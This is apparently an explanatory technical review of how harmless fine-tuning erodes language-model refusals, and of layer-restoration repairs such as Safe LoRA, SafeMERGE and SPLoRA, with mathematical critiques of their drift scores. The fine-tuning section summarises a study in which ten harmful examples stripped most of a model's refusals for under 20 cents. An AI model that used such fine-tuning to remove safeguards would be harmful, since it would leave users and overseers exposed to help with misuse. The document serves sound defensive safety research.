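# Restoring selected transformer layers from a safety-aligned model: where refusal sits and how drift is measured

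## Fine-tuning, lost refusals and the idea of restoring some layers

Most language models that companies release to the public have had safety training, which teaches them to decline requests for help with fraud, malware and the like. Developers often train such a model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, and this can weaken the refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. Restoring selected layers is one way to repair the damage. The developer compares the fine-tuned model with a safer one, picks out the layers that have changed in a suspect way, and shifts their weights back towards the safer model's. The other layers stay as fine-tuning left them, in the hope that the model will keep its new skill and regain its refusals.

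### Layers, weights and updates

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, turns text into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list is the hidden state. It passes through a stack of transformer layers, which researchers number from 0 at the input; Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta that appears often in this literature, has 32. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state *h*. Each computes a correction and adds it on, so that a layer, leaving out some rescaling steps, amounts to this:

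h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The weights are the numbers inside these parts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations, including the hidden state, are the numbers the network computes afresh for each input. The hidden state passes through every layer, so changing the weights of layer 5 alters the input to layer 20. A layer's activations can therefore drift even when its own weights have not changed.

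The weights of one transformer layer are stored in several matrices. In Llama-family models, the attention part has four (query, key, value and output) and the MLP part has three (gate, up and down). An adapted matrix is any one of these that fine-tuning changes. Several papers call an adapted matrix a "layer", which can be confusing because one transformer layer may contain seven of them.

Much fine-tuning now uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original matrix W and trains only an update ΔW. This update is the product of two thin matrices and is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An update of rank 16 needs two matrices of 4,096 by 16, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many as W. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained 30.2 million weights to adapt all seven kinds of matrix in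 a model of 3.35 billion weights.

A repair involves several models. The base model has learned to predict text but has had no instruction or safety training. That training produces the aligned model, the chat or "instruct" version that the developer starts from. Further training on a task produces the fine-tuned model. Some repairs, such as the one proposed in *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), also use a safe model, which has had extra training on refusals so that it can supply weights for the repair. Drift is always measured relative to a reference model, usually the aligned one.

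### Harmless data, fewer refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to show that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the developers' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly did somewhat less damage, raising the share from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. Deliberate attacks did far more. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under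 20 cents, raised its share to 88.8%.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased Llama-2's harmfulness rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate did not rise with more passes over Alpaca. It was 27.3% after three passes and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may make the model forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it, but they did not decide between the two explanations.

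Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) reported a broader set of measurements in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, which presents SafeTune, a software library for inducing, measuring and repairing this kind of drift. They fine-tuned four aligned models on up to five kinds of harmless data each, for 16 combinations in all. Every run used one pass over the data and rank-16 LoRA updates to the attention matrices only. They then averaged the refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts. The table gives the change in percentage points; a dash marks a combination they did not run.

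| Aligned model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 models ended below their starting rate. Fine-tuning on mathematics had little effect on any model's rate, while fine-tuning on Dolly's general instructions lowered it sharply in every model. The effect of code varied by model. It left Qwen3-4B almost unchanged but took Llama-3.2-3B from 78.1% to 13.6%. The type of data therefore does not predict the damage, and a developer has to measure it for each model. Each figure comes from one run with one random seed, so gaps of a few points are hard to interpret.

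The mild effect of fine-tuning on mathematics may well be specific to this recipe. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the same set of school mathematics problems, and the share of its answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose from 5.0% to 27.8%. However, the two teams used different prompts and different scores, and the choice of score matters a good deal.

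### What a safety score counts

To score a model, an evaluator sends it harmful prompts and then has to sort thousands of answers. One method, pattern matching, needs little computation. A program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The other method uses a second language model as a judge. Some judges are classifiers trained for this task, often called guards, and others are general models that receive a written policy and a marking scheme along with the answer. Seth and colleagues use both methods. They use a matcher that looks for refusal openings on AdvBench, one of their seven prompt sets, and model judges on the other six.

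Pattern matching can flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones. Qi and colleagues compared it with their GPT-4 judge on the same answers. In one case, the model was asked for a scientific article linking vaccines to autism and instead wrote one explaining that no good evidence for a link exists. The matcher flagged this reply as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase, while the judge gave it the best possible grade. Another reply explained how to smuggle drugs onto a flight, but the matcher passed it because it contained the word "illegal", which was on the list of refusal phrases. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned for one pass over Alpaca, the matcher flagged 44.6% of its answers and the judge gave 31.8% the worst grade. The original model's figures were 11.2% and 5.5%, so both methods show a large rise, though they differ on its size.

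A better judge does not remove the deeper difficulty, which is that refusing and being judged safe are different measurements. The guard that Nikkumbh and colleagues used, Qwen3Guard, attaches two separate labels to each answer: whether it is a refusal, and whether its content is safe. Their aligned model refused 71.1% of harmful English prompts, yet the guard flagged only 6.9% of the answers. At least 22% were therefore neither refusals nor flagged. Such an answer might change the subject or offer only general information. After harmless fine-tuning in English, Korean and Chinese, the labels moved apart:

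| Language of the prompts | Change in refusals | Change in flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | −5.3 | +0.9 |
| Korean | −10.3 | +12.7 |
| Chinese | −8.1 | +4.4 |
| Swahili (not in the training data) | −9.3 | +0.3 |

For English and Swahili, the rise in flagged answers is too small to tell from chance. Counting only refusals would suggest similar damage in Korean and Swahili, while counting flagged answers would suggest damage in Korean but not in Swahili.

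Guards also make errors. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them, and each confirmed that harmful answers had become more common. They estimated rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, while the guard had measured a rise of 14.1 points for the same training run. One author had read smaller samples and detected no rise. The guard's flag rate for Korean answers to harmless prompts was also 5.5 points higher for the fine-tuned models, which suggests that it reacts partly to how fine-tuned models write.

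The choice of prompts also matters. For Llama-3.1-8B after medical training, Seth and colleagues found a refusal rate of 79.5% on HarmBench prompts and 22.1% on AdvBench prompts. They scored only AdvBench by pattern matching, so the gap may come from the prompts, the scoring or both. They also trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but its rate on prompts that invited unlawful discrimination in lending fell from 8.3% to zero.

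A high refusal rate does not prove that a model is safe, because a model that declined every request would score 100%. Careful evaluations therefore also measure over-refusal (the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly declines) and ability on ordinary tasks.

### One mixing weight, or one for each layer

Suppose a developer has an aligned model with weights A and a fine-tuned one with weights F. Linear interpolation blends them number by number:

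W = (1 − α)·A + α·F

The mixing weight α is the share of the fine-tuned update that the developer keeps, so α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 gives the aligned one. With LoRA, F equals A + ΔW, so the formula reduces to A + α·ΔW, and interpolating means shrinking the update. When Nikkumbh and colleagues shrank an update to a quarter of its full strength, it raised the flagged share of Korean answers by 4.0 points instead of 12.7, and they detected no fall in the score on ordinary tasks. The experiment gives little evidence of how much skill is lost by shrinking an update, because this fine-tuning had made the model worse at its own task (from 6.32 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale).

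A single α treats every layer alike. Nothing in the arithmetic requires that, and each layer ℓ can have a mixing weight of its own:

Wₗ = (1 − αₗ)·Aₗ + αₗ·Fₗ

Restoring selected layers is a special case in which the developer sets αₗ = 1 for each layer that should stay unchanged and a lower value for each layer under repair. If the donor is a safe model, its weights replace A.

In a toy network with two layers and one weight in each, fine-tuning moves the weight of layer 0 from 2.0 to 3.0 and that of layer 1 from 1.0 to 0.6. We assume that the change in layer 0 raises accuracy on the new task by 8 points and lowers the refusal rate by 10, while the change in layer 1 raises accuracy by 2 points and lowers the refusal rate by 40. We also assume that these effects scale with α and add up across layers.

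| α for layer 0 | α for layer 1 | Resulting weights | Accuracy gained | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 and 0.6 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.8 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 and 0.68 | 8 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 and 1.0 | 8 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 and 0.6 | 2 | 40 |

With one global weight, keeping 8 points of accuracy means losing 40 points of refusals. Restoring layer 1 alone keeps the same 8 points and loses only 10 points of refusals. Restoring layer 0 instead would lose most of the new skill and recover very few refusals, even though that layer moved the furthest. In a real network, the effects of restoring different layers do not simply add up, because each layer works on the output of earlier layers.

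### Why a blend of two models works at all

Blending the weights of two good models may give a bad one, because a neural network is not linear in its weights. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that averaging networks trained from different random starting points typically gives a network no better than an untrained one. Part of the reason is that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so unit 7 in one network may do the job of unit 412 in another, and averaging mixes unrelated features. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a shared starting point largely avoids this problem, because fine-tuning leaves each unit in the role it already had.

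The favourable case is called linear mode connectivity. Two models have it when the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) stays low all along the straight line between their weights. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), pairs of identical image networks shared the first part of their training and then continued separately under different random noise. Once the shared part was long enough, about 2,000 steps for one small network, interpolating between the two copies did not raise the error at any later stage of training. According to Song and Zheng, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the average loss of the two models by at most (K/8)·‖F − A‖², where K limits how sharply the loss surface curves and ‖F − A‖ is the distance between the models' weights. Halving that distance cuts the bound to a quarter, and fine-tuning tends to move the weights only a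 little.

Averaging successive states of a single training run was an established technique by 2018. WiSE-FT, a method Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2021, is closer to the present problem. They worked with CLIP, an image classifier that handles unfamiliar kinds of pictures well but loses some of that robustness when fine-tuned on ImageNet. Interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights improved accuracy on unfamiliar pictures by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. They recommended α = 0.5 when no better information is available. The global repair described above uses the same interpolation to recover refusals instead of robustness.

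Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) went on to average many fine-tuned versions of one model in *Model soups*, and one of their variants was an early use of separate weights for each layer. Learning one mixing weight per model gave 80.89% on ImageNet. Learning one per model and layer raised this only to 81.37%, with a slightly lower score on unfamiliar pictures. The paper also shows that averaging can fail even when the models share a starting point. An average of 32 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT-large, whose learning rates spanned a factor of a thousand, scored 15.8 on a paraphrase test where the best single copy scored 88.8.

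In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined the task vector τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. One can scale this vector by any λ, including a negative one, and add it to a model. They trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) addresses the reverse of the problem here, the loss of abilities through alignment training. It blends the weights of the models from before and after that training, with a separate ratio for each of three parts of the transformer, on the grounds that layers differ in how they trade alignment against forgetting.

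Given these results, a partly restored model will probably still produce sensible text. But it may not refuse harmful requests, since a model can have low loss on ordinary data and still answer them fluently.

The size of a change also doesn't reveal what it does. Nikkumbh and colleagues built two random updates as large as the real one in every adapted matrix, and detected no rise in flagged Korean answers from either (+0.3 and −0.3 points, against +14.1 for the real update). Ilharco and colleagues found similarly that adding a random vector of matching size to GPT-2 left the share of toxic outputs at 4.8%. A developer who wants to restore only some layers therefore needs to know two separate things: which layers fine-tuning changed and in what direction, and which layers matter for refusal, so that restoring them would bring the refusals back.

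## Measuring drift in the weights: cosine similarity and projection scores

The obvious way to see which matrices fine-tuning changed is to compare each one before and after. For two matrices A and B of the same shape, the inner product ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the norm ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The cosine similarity combines them:

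cos(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖·‖B‖)

The cosine similarity of two matrices A and B is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are opposed. On raw weights it is nearly useless, because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the original values dominate the result. If an update is orthogonal to the original matrix W and has 1 per cent of its norm, the cosine between the old and new weights is 1/√(1 + 0.01²), or about 0.99995. Reversing the update's direction gives the same value, and making the update ten times larger still gives 0.995.

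Repair methods therefore examine the update ΔW rather than W. The norm of ΔW measures how far the weights moved, but interpreting its direction requires a reference to compare it with.

### The alignment difference V

The comparison that several methods now use comes from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. For each adapted matrix, they subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's:

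V = W_aligned − W_base

Companies often release both models, so computing V requires no data or training. Hsu and colleagues apply LoRA updates only to the query and value matrices, which gives 64 adapted matrices in Llama-2-7B, each with its own V.

V includes every change between the two releases, including those from the training that taught the model to hold a conversation, so it may not be specific to safety. Hsu and colleagues tried a narrower version, in which the chat model after harmful fine-tuning replaced the base model. When they used each version to repair a model trained only on harmful examples, the harmfulness scores were very close across 11 categories of misuse. For Qwen-2, Djuhera and colleagues tried building the subspace with a model tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the projections stayed the same, and the main effect was a shift in the scale of the scores.

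One could compute cos(ΔW, V), whose sign would separate updates that continue the alignment training from updates that reverse it. But a LoRA update has low rank, which limits how large the cosine can be. A rank-8 update can align with at most eight of V's directions, so if V's squared norm were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the largest possible cosine would be √(8/4096), or about 0.044. Real alignment differences are probably less evenly spread, but the maximum may still be low.

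Hsu and colleagues instead compare ΔW with a subspace. They assume that weight space is orderly enough for the subtraction to extract a "safety-related vector", and that projecting an update onto the space this vector defines keeps the part compatible with safety. This reasoning has a gap, because projecting onto V as a single vector would turn every update into a multiple of V, while their formula projects onto the space spanned by V's columns, which is usually far larger.

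### From the projector to the score ρ

The standard formula for projecting onto the column space of V is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying ΔW by Ĉ replaces each column of ΔW with the nearest point in that space. When a matrix acts on a hidden state h as Wh, its columns determine the directions in which it can write its output. ĈΔW is thus the part of the update that writes in directions where alignment training also wrote.

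Suppose V is a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and fine-tuning adds 3 to the top left entry and 4 to the bottom left. The projector keeps the 3 and sets the 4 to zero. The inner product of the update with its projection is 9, and their norms are 5 and 3, so the cosine between them is 9/15, or 0.6.

In practice Hsu and colleagues replace Ĉ with something cheaper:

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

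They give two reasons. C takes 0.0086 seconds to compute on an H100 graphics processor, while Ĉ takes 2.17 seconds, about 250 times as long. C also did somewhat better when they used each version to repair Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on 100 harmful examples and repair with C, the model had a mean harmfulness of 1.055 on GPT-4's five-point scale and scored 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. With Ĉ, it scored 1.18 and 5.96.

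The time saved hardly matters, because 64 matrices at 2.17 seconds each take less than two and a half minutes, and this is done only once. The evidence for better quality comes mainly from the harmful data. After training on Alpaca, the two versions scored 1.05 and 1.06 for harmfulness and 6.35 and 6.30 on MT-Bench. These differences are smaller than the variation between the paper's own results, since its main comparison reports 1.09 and 5.62 for Safe LoRA with the same model and data.

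C is not really an approximation to Ĉ, because it rescales each direction according to how strongly V acts along it, and applying it a second time rescales that direction again. Ĉ is a projector, which leaves vectors already in its subspace unchanged, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

The projection score is the cosine between the update and its image under C:

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

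Hsu and colleagues select a matrix for repair when its ρ falls below the threshold τ. In one experiment, with Llama-2 fine-tuned to summarise dialogues, they set τ at 0.35 and selected seven of the 64 matrices. They read a low score as a sign that the update deviates from the alignment difference, and hypothesise that this deviation is the root cause of the lost safety. Djuhera and colleagues use the same ρ in SafeMERGE to decide which matrices to blend with a safe model. They refer to "layer activations" in their introduction, but the formula contains only weights.

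### What the score measures

One can work out what ρ responds to from its definition. The steps below are a derivation, not an experimental result.

Any matrix V has a set of mutually orthogonal output directions u₁, u₂ and so on, called its left singular directions, and a singular value σᵢ that gives its strength along each. Write λᵢ for σᵢ², with λᵢ = 0 for any direction V does not reach. Multiplying by VVᵀ scales whatever lies along uᵢ by λᵢ. Now let eᵢ be the share of the update's energy along uᵢ:

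eᵢ = ‖uᵢᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

These shares add up to 1. The two quantities that make up the cosine become

⟨ΔW, VVᵀΔW⟩ = ‖ΔW‖²·Σλᵢeᵢ

‖VVᵀΔW‖² = ‖ΔW‖²·Σλᵢ²eᵢ

The division by ‖V‖ in C cancels, which leaves

ρ = Σλᵢeᵢ / √(Σλᵢ²eᵢ)

The numerator is the average of λ over the directions that the update uses, weighted by energy. The denominator is the root mean square of the same numbers. A mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so the formula can also take this form, where c is the standard deviation of λ divided by its mean:

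ρ = 1/√(1 + c²)

So ρ measures how even V's strength is across the directions the update uses. It equals 1 whenever λ has the same positive value for all of them, whether V is strong or weak along them. A threshold of 0.7 selects a matrix when the standard deviation of λ exceeds about 1.02 times its mean.

This has an odd consequence. Take a V with just two directions, one with λ = 100 and the other with λ = 1, and move the update's energy step by step from the weak one to the strong one:

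| Share of energy on the strong direction | ρ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

ρ is highest in the first row of the table and drops sharply once a little of the update's energy lies in the strong direction. If it measured agreement with alignment training, it should rise all the way down the table. A threshold of 0.7 would select an update that puts 10% of its energy in the strong direction but not one that avoids that direction entirely.

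The exact projector, which sets λ to 1 inside the subspace and 0 outside, is better behaved. Its score is √p, where p is the share of the update's energy inside the subspace. In the earlier example, 9 of the 25 units of energy lay inside, so the score is 0.6. But the score can't distinguish between updates if V is square and has full rank, meaning that none of its singular values is zero. The columns of V then span the whole space, so Ĉ is the identity matrix and every update scores 1.

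That makes the results for Ĉ puzzling. Hsu and colleagues found that projecting with Ĉ lowered the harmfulness score of the model trained on harmful examples from 4.66 to 1.18. But the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 rows and columns, so the projection would have changed nothing if their alignment differences, V, had full rank. Either V lacks full rank for these matrices, or rounding error spoiled the inverse. Rounding error is quite possible because computing VᵀV squares the singular values. If the singular values of V span a factor of 10,000, those of VᵀV span a factor of 100 million, which is more than single-precision arithmetic can resolve.

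### A two-by-two example

A small case shows what ρ leaves out. Let V be diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that λ is 4 for the first direction and 1 for the second. If the update is V itself, then VVᵀV is diag(8, 1). The inner product is 2·8 + 1·1 = 17 and the norms are √5 and √65, which gives ρ = 17/√325, or 0.943. Other updates follow in the same way:

| Update ΔW | cos(ΔW, V) | ρ |
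|---|---|---|
| V, more of the same change | 1 | 0.943 |
| −V, the change undone | −1 | 0.943 |
| diag(1, 0), the stronger direction only | 0.894 | 1 |
| diag(0, 1), the weaker direction only | 0.447 | 1 |
| 1 in the top right corner, zeros elsewhere | 0 | 1 |
| diag(1, −2) | 0 | 0.8 |

An update that adds V a second time gets the same score as one that subtracts V, even though subtracting V would return the matrix to its state before any alignment training. The scores match because ΔW appears on both sides of the cosine, so a minus sign cancels. No update can have a negative ρ, because neither λ nor e is ever negative.

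The code listing in *Safe LoRA* matches the derivation. It multiplies V by its transpose, divides by the norm, and replaces the update if the cosine between CΔW and ΔW is below τ. No line compares ΔW with V directly or otherwise recovers the sign.

Djuhera and colleagues write that SafeMERGE merges layers only when their updates become "sufficiently orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction", which does not match the formula. The formula does not support "opposed", because −V and V get the same score. It does not support "orthogonal" either, if the word refers to V as a direction in weight space, because two updates in the table are orthogonal to V and one of them has the highest possible score. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would select V itself for repair and leave that orthogonal update alone.

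The score ρ also doesn't account for which inputs trigger an update. For example, the update with a 1 in the top right corner writes in V's stronger output direction but responds to an input that V does not map to that direction. Because C multiplies ΔW from the left, ρ depends only on the directions in which the update writes, and rotating the input side of ΔW leaves every eᵢ unchanged. An update triggered by requests for malware and one triggered by algebra problems could therefore have identical scores, though only the malware update would be likely to affect refusals.

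Applying one threshold to every matrix creates another problem. An update that is unrelated to V and spreads its energy evenly over all d output directions scores √(k/d), where k = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is roughly the number of directions over which V spreads its own energy. Such an update would score 0.5 in a matrix where k is a quarter of d, and 0.8 in one where k is 64% of d. A threshold of 0.7 would select the first matrix but not the second, solely because of the shape of V. One remedy would be to score random updates of the same rank for each matrix and measure how far the real update's score differs from theirs.

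A low ρ is not, by itself, evidence that fine-tuning pushed a matrix against its safety training. Selecting by ρ may still pick useful matrices in practice, for reasons the rule's designers did not have in mind.

### Cosine against Euclidean distance

Djuhera and colleagues defend cosine similarity because it ignores the size of an update. They argue that fine-tuning may change a matrix a lot without making the model less safe, and that a distance measure would flag the matrix just for changing. The general point is sound, and it fits the finding by Nikkumbh and colleagues that random updates as large as a harmful one did no detectable damage.

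To test the choice, they ran SafeMERGE on two models fine-tuned on GSM8K, once with the cosine and once with Euclidean distance as the criterion. They measured accuracy on GSM8K and the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts:

| Model | Version | GSM8K accuracy | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Aligned, before fine-tuning | 73.80 | 11.30 |
| | Fine-tuned | 78.24 | 28.30 |
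| | Repaired, Euclidean distance | 42.10 | 17.40 |
| | Repaired, cosine | 78.50 | 8.80 |
| Qwen-2-7B | Aligned, before fine-tuning | 58.38 | 18.20 |
| | Fine-tuned | 70.13 | 25.30 |
| | Repaired, Euclidean distance | 45.30 | 15.80 |
| | Repaired, cosine | 72.90 | 8.20 |

Djuhera and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is a substantially more reliable proxy for lost safety than Euclidean distance. But the gap between the two is too large to be explained easily by a worse choice of matrices. With Euclidean distance, Llama-3.1 ended almost 32 points below the aligned model, which had never been fine-tuned on mathematics. If the wrong matrices had only lost their fine-tuning, accuracy should have fallen back towards the aligned model's 73.80. When the same team blended every weight of the fine-tuned Llama with the aligned model, accuracy was still 77.10.

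The two runs probably differed in something besides the measure, and the number of merged matrices is an obvious candidate. The cosine criterion selected 29 of Llama-3.1's 64 adapted matrices and 34 of Qwen-2's 56 for merging. For Euclidean distance, the paper doesn't report the number merged, the threshold, or which two matrices the distance is measured between. A fair comparison would rank the matrices by each measure, merge the top 29 both times with the same mixing weight, and add a run with 29 matrices chosen at random. Without those controls, the experiment shows only that one setup with Euclidean distance went badly wrong, which is weak evidence about the measure itself.

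If the distance was the one between ΔW and CΔW, it also depends on the scale of V. Multiplying V by a constant leaves the cosine unchanged, but CΔW grows or shrinks with V. For V = diag(2, 1), C multiplies the two directions by 1.79 and 0.45. If V is divided by 100, these factors drop to 0.018 and 0.0045, so CΔW nearly vanishes and the distance is close to the norm of ΔW. This distance therefore makes sense only if C is a true projector.

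### The E-DIEM distance

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, reach the opposite verdict and select matrices by a distance. Their method, SPLoRA, removes the LoRA update from any matrix that scores too high. It uses the exact projector, here called P, and starts from the Euclidean distance between an update and its projection:

d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖

Their case against the cosine is that it loses its power to discriminate when vectors have very many dimensions. Plain distances have a similar weakness. For two random matrices with n entries each, drawn independently with unit variance, the distance is close to √(2n). With 4,096 rows and columns that comes to about 5,793, and with normally distributed entries it varies by only about 1 from pair to pair. Tessari and Hogan proposed a correction in 2024, the Dimension Insensitive Euclidean Metric or DIEM, which subtracts the expected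 distance and rescales the remainder:

DIEM = (s_max − s_min)/σ² · (d − √(2n))

Here s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest possible distances and σ² is the variance of the distance. Ao and colleagues object that the weights of a language model are not random draws. They tend to be sparse and long-tailed, so that the theoretical expectation is wrong and a few outliers inflate the variance. Their empirical version, E-DIEM, replaces the expected distance with the mean of d over all the adapted matrices, and the variance with the interquartile range (IQR), the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

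E-DIEM = (s_max − s_min)/IQR · (d − mean of d)

SPLoRA removes an update when this score reaches a threshold, or removes a fixed number of updates with the highest scores.

Within one model, the correction does not affect the choice of matrices, because E-DIEM ranks them in the same order as plain Euclidean distance. The mean, the IQR and the extremes are the same for every matrix in the model, so E-DIEM subtracts a constant from each distance d and multiplies the result by a positive constant. For example, five matrices with distances 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 have a mean of 5 and an IQR of 2. If s_max and s_min are the extremes of the data, the scores are −13.5, −9, −4.5, 0 and 27. If they are the two quartiles, as one sentence in the paper suggests, the multiplier is 1 and the scores are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6. The order is the same either way. The rescaling may help a developer use one threshold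 across models.

The argument from high dimensions is also weaker against ρ than against most cosines. Two unrelated random vectors with millions of entries have a cosine near zero, but ρ compares an update with its own projection, which are related. With the exact projector, ρ depends on the share of the update's energy inside the subspace, and it can take any value up to 1 regardless of the number of dimensions.

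What d adds is size. By Pythagoras' theorem,

d = ‖ΔW‖·√(1 − p)

where p is again the share of the update's energy inside the subspace. Consider an update of norm 1 with 75% of its energy outside, and another of norm 4 with only 10% outside. Their distances are 0.87 and 1.26, so E-DIEM would put the larger update first in line for removal. The cosines are 0.50 and 0.95, and a cosine rule would start with the smaller one. This is exactly the mixing of size and direction that Djuhera and colleagues warn about. It is not obviously a mistake, though. A tiny update in a bad direction may do no harm, and a rule based on the cosine has no way to discount it.

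Full rank is a more serious problem here than in Safe LoRA, which normally uses C. Ao and colleagues apply P to the query, key, value and output matrices, which are all square in Llama-2-7B. If V had full rank, every distance and the IQR would be zero, so E-DIEM would be undefined. They mention the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works when V lacks full rank. In practice, it discards singular values below some cutoff. The cutoff would then determine which directions count as aligned, and could affect the ranking of the matrices.

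To test the choice of metric, Ao and colleagues ran an experiment with a variant called SRLoRA. It selects matrices by E-DIEM but then replaces each update with its projection, as Safe LoRA does, instead of deleting it. They fine-tuned four aligned models on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The table gives, in order, the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that contained no refusal phrase, GPT-4's mean harmfulness score, and ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of the model's summaries overlaps with that of reference summaries.

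| Model | Selection | No refusal phrase | Harmfulness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Cosine | 8.57 | 1.32 | 29.15 |
| | E-DIEM | 6.73 | 1.05 | 31.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Cosine | 9.37 | 1.76 | 29.25 |
| | E-DIEM | 6.23 | 1.49 | 30.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | Cosine | 9.40 | 1.43 | 36.03 |
| | E-DIEM | 9.07 | 1.22 | 36.91 |
| Gemma-7B | Cosine | 33.56 | 2.35 | 33.70 |
| | E-DIEM | 29.65 | 2.03 | 33.34 |

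All four models were safer on both measures when matrices were selected by E-DIEM, and only Gemma lost a little ROUGE. These differences are modest compared with the effect of repair itself. Without repair, 25.32% of Llama-2's answers and 70.46% of Gemma's contained no refusal phrase. The comparison isolates the effect of the metric only if both methods replaced the same number of matrices and used the same projector, because projecting more matrices tends to make a model safer however they are chosen.

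A Euclidean ranking did slightly better than a cosine ranking in one paper and much worse in the other. The papers also differed in training data, number of adapted matrices and repair method, any of which could matter more than the metric. Running both rankings on a single fine-tuned model, with the number of repaired matrices held fixed, would test the metric's effect with little compute.

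## Measuring drift in the activations: similarity, probes and refusal directions

Comparing activations can show which prompts an update affects, which a weight score such as ρ cannot. The developer runs the same prompts through the reference and fine-tuned models, records the hidden state after every layer, and compares the two sets of states layer by layer.

Every token has its own hidden state, so the developer must also decide which token to read. Many studies use the last token before the answer begins. In a chat model, this token belongs to the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is. The main alternative is the last token of the request, and the two choices can lead to opposite impressions of the same model.

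### Three ways to compare hidden states

The simplest measure of drift is the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states, h and h′, on the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It doesn't measure changes in their length. It also changes little when all hidden states share a large common part, even if the part specific to the prompt changes a lot. For example, if the common part has length 10 and an orthogonal, prompt-specific part has length 1, reversing the prompt-specific part still gives a cosine of 0.98.

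Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole sets of prompts. The rows of a matrix X hold the reference model's states for n prompts, and the rows of Y hold the fine-tuned model's. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

CKA lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − CKA serves as a distance. CKA equals the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the inner products of the states for every pair of prompts, so it measures how well the prompts keep their arrangement relative to one another. It does not change if fine-tuning shifts all the states by the same vector, rotates them together or rescales them by the same factor.

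The third measure uses a refusal direction r, a unit vector along which the states for refused and answered requests differ. The change in projection is

d = ⟨h′ − h, r⟩

Unlike ρ, it is signed, so it distinguishes movement towards refusal from movement away from refusal. It doesn't measure movement orthogonal to r.

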